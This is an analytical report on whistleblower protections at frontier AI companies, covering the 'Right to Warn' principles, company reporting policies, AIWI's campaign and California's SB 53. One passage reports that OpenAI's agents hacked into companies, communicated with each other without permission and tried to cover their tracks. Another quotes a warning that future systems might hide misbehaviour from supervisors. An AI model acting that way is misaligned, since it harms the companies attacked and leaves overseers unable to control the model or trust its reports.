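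The anonymous channel would take more work. In Saunders's example, a report goes simultaneously to every board member, any relevant regulator and a government body with technical expertise, so that no single recipient could bury it. His example of a bad channel is a telephone line to one board member, who can recognise the caller and has a reason to keep embarrassing news quiet. The independent organisation would have to protect the company's secrets, but it could tell the public it had received several serious concerns about a particular issue.

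The signatories wanted the channel to be "verifiably" anonymous, so that staff would not have to rely on the company's word. Anonymity matters because employers can hardly punish someone they cannot identify. AIWI cites figures that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That share is high partly because most whistleblowers start internally, as they did in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021. Even in a well-built system, a report about a test that only four people worked on would come close to identifying its author.

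A culture of open criticism would let staff discuss problems in public before they became scandals. Saunders imagined a company that encourages researchers to post every month about how their safety work is going, including what is going badly. The company would break the principle if managers quietly reprimanded anyone who posted something negative. He also argued for separating trade secrets from other confidential information. Suppose colleagues say at work that they don't care whether their system makes fair decisions. An employee who repeats this outside reveals nothing a competitor could use, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement would still forbid it.

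### Publishing confidential information as a last resort

The remaining principle would stop a company from retaliating against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but said they should otherwise remain free to go to the public.

The signatories considered a process "adequate" if it reached the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI had introduced an anonymous hotline that spring, but it has published nothing to suggest that the hotline reached all three. So on the signatories' terms, its staff could have gone to the public immediately. These terms gave companies a reason to build an adequate process, because having one would make public disclosure less likely.

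The letter did not name anyone to decide whether a process had failed. In Saunders's example, company policy allows 30 days for a reply. An employee called Eve reports a concern, hears nothing in that time and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as possible. The company's silence is a clear failure. It would be harder to judge the process if, on the 29th day, the company told Eve that its experts had considered her concern and disagreed. Employees would have little protection if the company could decide whether that response was adequate, but if Eve could decide, almost any serious disagreement could justify publication. The independent organisation would be a natural judge, but the signatories did not propose that it should decide.

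Similar disputes can arise over whether someone disclosed a secret at all. In autumn 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety staff for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, replied that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. A promise not to punish legitimate disclosures would not have settled that dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what he had done.

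The last-resort principle also lacks the exception for trade secrets that applies to open criticism. Under it, employees need only avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. An engineer might therefore publish part of a training method if she thought nobody would understand the danger without it. One of Saunders's examples of bad conduct is an employee who ignores the anonymous process and posts a rant containing intellectual property. But even a careful disclosure is irreversible, and it could help a competitor or someone with dangerous aims.

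The signatories also did not say what should happen when an employee is wrong. Their wording covers any "risk-related" information, without requiring that the concern be reasonable. A company could have added the legal test of reasonable belief to its promise. That test would protect an engineer who misread an ambiguous result, but not one who ignored obvious evidence against her concern.

European law shows that a narrower version can work as a legal rule. In an appendix to its whistleblowing policy, OpenAI (2026) summarises the limited circumstances in which EU law may protect disclosure to the media or civil society, including when an employee reported the concern and nobody took appropriate action within the legal deadline, or when the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. These conditions leave room for argument, but a court can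 decide whether an employee met them, whereas the letter asked for voluntary promises with no outside judge.

How often employees would use such a right is uncertain. The journalist who wrote Transformer's overview had worked with many whistleblowers and found that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before approaching the media. That suggests most people would not go public lightly. But a company must also consider the exceptions, since one careless leak could do lasting damage.

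### Objections and replies

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, made the most detailed objection. He agreed that AI staff needed some kind of whistleblower protection, but thought that publishing a frontier company's confidential information could be dangerous. In his view the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary, which he called "obviously crazy". He would have accepted a narrower demand for freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

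Achiam also feared a loss of trust between safety researchers and their colleagues. He argued that AI companies had let staff talk publicly about catastrophic risk on the understanding that staff would not reveal secrets. If product teams thought a safety researcher might publish what she heard, they would stop inviting her to meetings. She would learn less about new models and have fewer chances to improve them.

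Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions knowing that her ethical concerns might delay or stop a launch. They trusted her to be reasonable, and they did not want to launch if there was a serious problem. Her experience is good evidence that companies can tolerate strong internal objections, but it doesn't fully answer Achiam, because her colleagues were not risking that she would publish confidential information.

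"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories wanted, since they accepted that staff should first use an internal process if an adequate one existed, and should keep disclosures to a minimum. But Achiam was right that the wording left much to the employee's judgement, especially while there was no adequate process.

Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, but that the last-resort principle went too far as written and that no company could credibly promise not to retaliate. He argued that in a real emergency, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he distinguished between dismissing someone, taking their equity and suing them for damages, and thought it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who sounded the alarm. This looks like a more realistic demand than the original.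 A company may have good reason to cut off a leaker's access to its secrets, but that doesn't justify ruining her financially.

Other critics complained that the signatories had revealed too little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo had said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was harsher. In *The Open Letter*, he called it baffling that people worried about the future of humanity had written about contracts instead of the dangers, and he told them to speak out and accept the consequences.

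Confidentiality agreements explain much of the vagueness, as Platformer acknowledged. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that the former employees still worried about legal liability if they spoke. In giving this advice, Hammond also overlooked what Kokotajlo had already risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's release.

Kokotajlo replied on a podcast that nobody needed OpenAI's internal secrets to understand the dangers of AGI, because public information was enough. That may be true of the general danger, but if public information were always enough, a right to disclose confidential information would matter much less. Hilton's example supports the right better, because only insiders could know whether OpenAI had given its testers enough time.

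Juliette Powell of New York University, who studied employee protests, told TechRepublic that open letters achieved little without public support, and that large technology companies were very unlikely to accept such terms and enforce them. She thought pressure on company boards or from investors might work better.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI also pointed to its anonymous hotline and to a new Safety and Security Committee that included board members. Ziegler answered that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

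Google declined to comment to the New York Times. Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Engadget (*AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*).

Companies have since made the most progress on non-disparagement. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped their standard non-disparagement clauses in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, highlighted that Anthropic had done so publicly. AIWI reported in early 2026 that Anthropic had scored 10 out of 10 in the institute's index for stating explicitly that its agreements could not prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta and xAI scored 0 because they had published no such protection.

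The letter's call for an anonymous channel has partly succeeded. The policy OpenAI published in January 2026 lets staff report safety concerns anonymously and go to public authorities without telling the company. But OpenAI's compliance team runs the hotline and decides whether a concern should go to senior leaders or to the board's committee. The policy does not automatically send reports to an independent expert organisation, so it lacks the simultaneous outside check that Saunders thought necessary.

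OpenAI's rules on open criticism fall further short. The company encourages internal debate, but its list of misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, such as media leaks. When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cited national security as a reason.

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have accepted the last-resort principle. OpenAI's policy recognises public disclosure only in its appendix on EU law. An OpenAI employee in Dublin who tells a newspaper about an imminent danger may therefore have legal protection, while a colleague in San Francisco could be fired for the same disclosure.

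### Jan Leike's reasons for leaving OpenAI

Some insiders made more specific claims in 2024. Jan Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team was trying to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people before anyone built such systems. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to this work, according to Lawfare.

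Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May, the day Vox published its first article about the exit agreements. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. His main charge was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, The Decoder reported. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

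Leike was well placed to know how much computing power his team received. His complaint concerned a public promise, which made it more useful than a general worry about company culture. But he gave no figures, so readers could not tell how far OpenAI had fallen short of the promised 20%. The principle of open criticism might have allowed him to publish the number, provided it did not reveal a trade secret.

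### William Saunders's testimony to the Senate

Saunders had worked on the same team and left OpenAI in February 2024. On 17 September he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he supported Leike's account, telling senators that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. This is useful corroboration, though both men came from one team and may have seen the dispute the same way.

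He also thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, using OpenAI's definition of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He based this partly on OpenAI's new model, o1, which he said had reached gold-medal level in an international computer science competition for which its predecessor would not have qualified. By December 2026, AI agents could work alone for long periods, but they did not yet outperform people at most kinds of paid work. His forecast could still prove right, since the three years end in September 2027.

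Saunders said AGI could cause catastrophic harm by carrying out cyberattacks on its own or by helping someone create new biological weapons. The warning about cyberattacks looks much stronger now than it did in 2024. KJZZ reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without permission and tried to cover their tracks. The damage was not catastrophic, but the attacks were autonomous and came from systems made by the company he had warned about. He had also told senators that future systems might hide misbehaviour from their supervisors. Many researchers outside the companies had given similar warnings, so these events do not show that he needed inside knowledge to make his.

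The biological risk is harder to assess. Saunders said that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and called it the first OpenAI system to show steps towards this kind of risk. That is a lesser capability than helping someone invent a new weapon. He also accused OpenAI of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and feared the company would miss dangerous capabilities in later models.

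His most specific claim was that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have allowed him and hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Outsiders could not have known this. Critics had said the letter lacked this kind of detail, and he provided it without explaining how anyone could exploit the weaknesses.

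Saunders asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for whistleblowers. He also wanted an independent oversight organisation and mandatory third-party testing before and after a model's release, with developers required to share the results. Nearly two years later, on 12 September 2026, Altman responded to safety concerns after that summer's hacks by saying that OpenAI would give third-party evaluators more access. This promise was voluntary, whereas Saunders had asked for a legal requirement.

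## The whistleblower policies that AI companies adopted

When the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for anonymous channels in June 2024, frontier AI companies had not made their whistleblower policies public. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024. Anthropic published only the part of its policy that deals with its safety framework, in December 2025. No other company among the nine graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published a whistleblower policy by June 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have described their policies in general statements or survey answers.

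These policies are promises by an employer, and in the United States they are often weaker than they look. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an internal policy gives staff rights they can enforce in court only if it says so explicitly and the employment contract does not take those rights back, as at-will clauses often do. (AIWI is short for the AI Whistleblower Initiative.)

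### OpenAI's first policy

In October 2024, OpenAI published a three-page whistleblower policy that applied to officers, employees and "extended workers", such as contractors. They could take a concern to a manager, human resources or the legal team, or report it anonymously through OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line. OpenAI prohibited retaliation even when a good-faith concern proved unfounded. It also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who had reported anonymously.

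The policy was much weaker on warnings about danger. OpenAI promised a fair and timely investigation of alleged misconduct, meaning breaches of the law or of company rules. It sent concerns about business or policy decisions, including product launches, to the team in charge of the subject. If an engineer thought a model was launching too early but could not point to a broken rule, her concern might go back to the people who had decided to launch it. OpenAI set no deadlines and gave feedback only case by case.

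### The revision of January 2026

On 12 January 2026 OpenAI replaced this document with a 13-page policy. The most important change was a new category, "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The employee does not need to identify a broken rule. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards against known misuse and gaps in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. As written, the policy covers an employee who warns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, even if no law forbids releasing the model.

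The procedure for these concerns is looser than the one for misconduct. When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest and normally provides an update within 30 days. It may also contact the person 30 to 45 days after some cases, including those about retaliation, to ask whether anyone has punished them.

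The procedure for AI safety concerns has none of those deadlines. The compliance team consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, the team can close the matter. Otherwise it can refer the concern to senior leaders, the board's safety committee or the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose advice OpenAI's leaders can override. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

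Treating the two kinds of report differently is defensible, because people can disagree about a model's safety without anyone having done wrong. But the review mainly checks who made a decision and what they knew. An employee who believes that senior leaders knowingly accepted too much risk may learn only that they made the decision. She gets the fuller procedure if she can allege that someone intentionally broke a safety policy, because OpenAI counts that as misconduct.

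AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In a preliminary assessment, AIWI found that the new version wholly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much they influenced the changes. The new policy still gives staff no right of appeal. Outside the European Union, it also does not require OpenAI to get a whistleblower's consent before sharing information that could identify them.

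Another gap in OpenAI's policy is misleading communications to regulators, evaluators or the public. OpenAI did not select these when the Future of Life Institute asked companies which concerns their policies explicitly covered. It did select breaches of law, breaches of its safety framework, credible safety concerns and pressure to compromise safety standards. Staff could still report a misleading statement that broke the law, but an explicit clause would also help in a case like Jacob Hilton's example of rushed testing.

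### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic's channel grew out of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the May 2025 version, the company committed to letting staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework, but it did not publish the detailed rules at the time. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that Anthropic had named three reporting channels on its website and planned to share more.

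By 18 December Anthropic had published its "RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy". According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through an outside service, NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer. Anthropic also promised to check whether it was following the policy, partly through external reviews. AIWI called this the first public commitment of its kind by a frontier AI company.

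Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the new text on 24 March. According to its change log, the revision added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Informal questions could help a researcher who is unsure whether a shortened test violates the RSP, because they can ask without accusing a colleague.

Anthropic's published whistleblower policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy broadly covers violations of law, company policies and its own standards, but has not published that policy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether employees are equally well protected when they report a danger that the RSP does not address.

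Because the channel is tied to the RSP, Anthropic can also narrow what staff may report by weakening the RSP. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced a unilateral commitment to pause development in certain circumstances with one that depends partly on what competitors do. Before that change, an employee who thought Anthropic was continuing when it had promised to pause could have reported a breach, but a breach would now be much harder to show. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but not using that freedom doesn't breach the policy. Under OpenAI's broader definition, she could report the danger even if no policy had been breached.

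### What Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have disclosed

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblower policy of its own. Google's code of conduct lists several reporting channels and prohibits retaliation against employees and its extended workforce. The company gave the Future of Life Institute more detail in a survey, but has not released the underlying policy. In late 2025, Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whether they would publish a whistleblower policy, and neither responded.

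Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff and summarises it in its public code of conduct. In 2026 it told the institute that it was also writing rules for reports about AI. These would cover breaches of its safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Reports, including an engineer's concern that the company was rushing a model, would ultimately reach an internal governance group, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, who is in charge of Meta's AI work.

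xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI's employees. Most internal policies apply mainly to a company's own workers, so this is a weak reason for secrecy. xAI has also stated that staff can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The word "imminent" could exclude a warning about a system still in development, which is when the company would have most time to act on it.

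The index cites Microsoft, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as an example of a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system and publishes annual statistics. The institute did not grade Microsoft.

### The policies compared

The table compares five companies on the same criteria. The entries for OpenAI come from its published policy. Those for Google, Meta and xAI rest largely on what the companies told the Future of Life Institute, which could not verify their answers independently.

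| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, contractors and other service providers; former staff where EU law requires it | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners | Employees and extended workforce | All Meta personnel | Employees |
| What staff may report | Law-breaking, breaches of company policy and dangers from its AI | Breaches of the RSP; other misconduct under an unpublished policy | Breaches of the code of conduct; AI risks, according to its survey answers | Breaches of the code of conduct; rules on AI risks in preparation | Some legal and policy breaches; no known terms specific to AI |
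| Who receives reports | Compliance; also managers, HR and Legal for misconduct | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Several channels; investigators not public | Several channels; senior AI staff under the planned rules | Not public |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes, with two-way contact | No evidence of two-way contact | Hotline; no evidence of two-way contact | No evidence |
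| Deadlines and feedback | Two business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for AI safety concerns | None known | Feedback terms unclear | None known | None known |
| Retaliation | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited, according to its survey answers |
| Going outside | Any public authority, without notice; the media only where EU law protects it | Public authorities | Public authorities; also the media in some cases, according to its survey answers | Public authorities | Government agencies, about imminent threats |
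| Published statistics | None | None | None | None | None |

All five companies prohibit retaliation. They differ much more in whether staff can report a danger that breaks no rule, and in what the company must do after a report. OpenAI's published policy is the clearest on whether staff can report such a danger. None of the companies has published a procedure that both sets deadlines for investigating a safety concern and gives the employee a right of appeal.

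### When company lawyers receive the reports

Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, the legal team received complaints and also answered questions about the policy. Transformer pointed out that the same team would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute.

Suppose an engineer tells a company lawyer that her manager cut short a test for dangerous capabilities. The lawyer represents the company and so must consider how the information could expose it to lawsuits or fines. The lawyer has no duty to protect the engineer's interests or to pass her report to the government, though she may think she is getting confidential advice.

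The conflict is worse if the company later fires her, because its lawyers already know what she reported and what evidence she has. If she sues, the company may claim that discussions of her report are covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. The privilege belongs to the company, so she cannot waive it to get documents that might help her case. AIWI noted that OpenAI's 2026 policy does not rule out using privilege in this way.

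OpenAI reduced the conflict in 2026 by putting its compliance team in charge of the hotline and of safety concerns. But AIWI found it unclear how independent that team is from legal, human resources (HR) and senior executives. In a misconduct case, the investigator also discusses the findings with HR and then reports to a manager to agree on the outcome.

Anthropic doesn't send reports about its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to the legal department by default, but its arrangement creates a different conflict of interest. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the RSP, so a report that the company has broken it may reflect badly on the officer's own work. The route to the president helps when someone accuses the officer directly, but helps less with a general failure to carry out the policy. The president is also a company executive.

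William Saunders suggested sending each report to the board and outside authorities at the same time, which would reduce these conflicts. The outside recipient would need enough technical knowledge to judge a complaint about model testing and enough authority to obtain the records. An external hotline provider that only forwards messages to the company has neither.

### The campaign for publication

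AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign on Capitol Hill on 30 July 2025, when OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its whistleblowing policy. According to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), more than 30 organisations and experts backed the campaign, including Transparency International and the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

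AIWI's *AI Companies* explains the campaign's two main demands. At a minimum, companies should publish their full whistleblower policies, so that outsiders can see who may report, who investigates and how staff can appeal. AIWI calls this "Level 1" transparency. For "Level 2", companies should then publish evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied whistleblowers were.

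The case for the first demand, that companies publish their whistleblowing policies, is strong. A reporting procedure contains no model weights or training methods, so publishing it would give competitors little advantage. Job applicants could compare employers, and current staff could read the rules without revealing their interest to a manager. Companies in other industries, including Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML, already publish their policies. In a 2024 study cited by AIWI, 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

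Statistics are harder to interpret. Ten reports in a year could mean that a company has few problems or that its staff are afraid to use the hotline. A small company might also have to combine categories to avoid identifying someone. But readers would still learn much more from several years of published figures on retaliation and outcomes than from a written promise.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

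Anthropic published its policy five months after the campaign began. AIWI described Anthropic as the first major AI company to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That seems a little generous, since California had passed a law in September requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Given the timing, both the law and the campaign plausibly played a part. By the following summer, Google, Meta and xAI had still not published their full policies despite the campaign.

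### The AI Safety Index scores

The July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index includes the most detailed comparison of the policies. The Future of Life Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and survey answers available by 3 June. It took most of the criteria from an international standard on whistleblowing systems, guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some about AI, such as protection for reporting breaches of a company's safety framework. It gave a zero where it found no information.

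Anthropic scored 5.7 overall, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. AIWI supported the research, so the index is not a fully independent check on AIWI's assessments.

The differences among the top three are too small to support a ranking. For example, OpenAI scored zero on the index for anonymous two-way communication. Yet OpenAI states in its policy that the Integrity Line lets the company communicate with people who file reports while keeping them anonymous, and AIWI listed this as a strength of even the 2024 version. The overall score is the average of the scores for five groups of points. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI to about 5.6, level with Google.

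Google's score depends heavily on answers about a policy that outsiders cannot read. Google received full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed or danger is imminent. If its policy protects such disclosure, it comes closer than any other company's to the last-resort principle in the "Right to Warn" letter.

OpenAI's answer to a similar question shows that a company's answer can suggest much broader protection than its policy gives. The question covered disclosures to outside parties, including journalists, when internal channels fail. OpenAI selected "full" protection and added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. But the policy protects disclosures to the media only where EU law does. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's answer is similarly broader than its policy unless Google publishes the policy.

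Every company received zero for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works, for independent certification, and for monitoring retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. Only Meta received any points for training staff and investigators. A zero may mean only that a company has not disclosed a practice, but disclosure would help employees decide whether to trust the system.

A panel of seven experts also graded the companies on overall governance, which includes their legal structure and treatment of critics. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Reviewers thought Meta's conduct undermined a reasonable policy. Meta had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging Meta. She faced a $50,000 fine for each breach.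 AI staff at Meta could reasonably take the case as a sign of how the company treats critics, even though the book was not mainly about AI safety.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There is little good evidence on what staff think of these policies. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and reports that "a large share" did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. It does not give the exact share or the number of people interviewed. People who agree to speak to a whistleblower organisation may be unusually worried about their employer.

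AIWI's interviews and anonymous survey still help explain why someone might avoid an internal reporting channel. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers were automatically told which employees had attended training on internal reporting. If so, this discouraged employees from learning about the channel before they had anything to report.

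Ordinary anti-retaliation rules deal poorly with subtle forms of retaliation. An employee can usually prove that her company dismissed her, but she will find it much harder to prove that colleagues stopped inviting her to meetings because she made a report. OpenAI includes deliberate isolation in its definition of retaliation, which is better than listing only dismissal and demotion, but the company would still have to establish why the colleagues acted as they did.

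Companies could measure trust fairly cheaply with an anonymous survey. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its index records no such published survey from any of the nine companies. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a 70% result could hide serious distrust within a small safety team. Results broken down by department would be more useful, provided each group was large enough to protect anonymity.

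### The case for internal channels

An internal report can reach someone who can fix a problem quickly. If an engineer discovers on Monday that a test was faulty, her company can repeat it before a launch on Thursday. A regulator would first have to understand the system and obtain the records. Colleagues may also know about a safeguard she missed. An internal conversation also does not expose trade secrets or dangerous technical details. OpenAI encourages staff to discuss safety concerns through normal work channels first, saying that judging them often takes a lot of context.

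Research from other industries gives some support for encouraging internal reporting. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits, so a large number of reports is not necessarily a sign of a badly run company. This correlation doesn't show that reporting caused the better outcomes, because well-managed companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws. The study also concerned ordinary corporate misconduct, which is often easier to recognise than a dangerous AI capability.

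AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, a firm that sells whistleblowing software. Among companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the damage. EQS has a commercial interest in that result. The result is also weak evidence about safety concerns that cause no immediate financial loss.

### The case that they contain complaints

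Critics worry that internal channels mainly help a company identify unhappy employees and give it time to prepare. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid them, especially when the legal department handles reports, according to AIWI. The group's concern is partly legal, because the US Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover someone who reports only inside the company and not to the SEC. An employee who follows her employer's advice to report internally first could therefore miss out on that protection.

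A serious warning can also go unaddressed in an internal process without anyone deliberately suppressing it. For example, the compliance team may consult an expert, who says that the responsible team has considered the risk, and then close the case. Each step may be reasonable, but nobody outside that chain has checked the judgement of the responsible team, which may be under pressure to launch. OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns allows this outcome, and employees who disagree with the outcome cannot appeal.

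Internal channels are weakest when the company's leaders are part of the problem. A hotline should work well for an engineer who finds a mistake her superiors do not know about and would want to correct, but it is much less likely to help if they know about the risk and have accepted it for commercial reasons. AIWI therefore advises insiders to consider whether a report fits their leaders' interests, and to consult an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern.

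That advice seems sound, but finding a lawyer takes time, and many safety problems are small enough that a conversation with a colleague would solve them. For serious concerns, an employee at OpenAI can report internally and make sure that a public authority also has the information.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how often either route leads to a correction, because the companies do not publish outcomes. According to AIWI, Anthropic has gone slightly further than the others by informally giving METR some information about how staff used its channel, as part of a review under the RSP. Regular figures would be more useful, particularly on how many safety reports led a company to change a test or delay a launch, and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later.

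## Laws in force in California and the European Union

Since January 2026, California has protected some AI employees who report a catastrophic danger even if their company has broken no law. This protection comes from SB 53, a state law that also requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

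### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after heavy industry opposition. Its whistleblower clauses would have covered employees, contractors, advisers and board members who identified a risk of serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The bill would also have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

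Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Early drafts of SB 53, Wiener's next bill, also covered contractors and board members. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed both groups, along with most ordinary employees, from the bill's new protection. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

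### Which companies and employees SB 53 covers

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as a large developer. Both lists have probably grown since then. xAI, for example, now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold for large developers. But developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders can't always tell which companies the law covers.

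SB 53 newly protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. All other employees keep their existing protection under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers reports of lawbreaking, now including violations of SB 53.

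California's older whistleblower protection has become more useful because SB 53 gave companies new duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

These duties would help in Jacob Hilton's example of rushed testing at OpenAI. A large developer that fails to follow its framework now breaks state law, so any employee with reasonable cause to believe this has happened can report it to the attorney general. This may be the most valuable change SB 53 made for whistleblowers. But companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

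The new protection matters most when a company has followed its own rules. Suppose tests show that a model can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and the company releases it without breaching its framework. The researcher responsible for the tests could warn the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully punish her for it. A product engineer who read the same results would probably lack that protection, because managing such risks is not her job. A contractor who helped run the tests would lack it too, even if he knew as much as the researcher.

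Leaving out contractors is a serious gap. The San Francisco Public Press reports that they often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and the Institute for Law & AI says companies frequently use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Outside evaluators have no protection either, according to the institute. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she could not count on it.

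The law also leaves unclear which employees it covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can be a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. The law could therefore cover anyone who works on information security, though a narrower reading would cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but until then employees can't be sure whether they are covered.

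Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't expressly protect disclosure to the press or the public, even in an emergency. The institute also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. If members of Congress don't count, an employee who sent evidence to a senator, as the whistleblowers behind the 2024 complaint to the SEC did, might not be protected.

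### The catastrophe threshold

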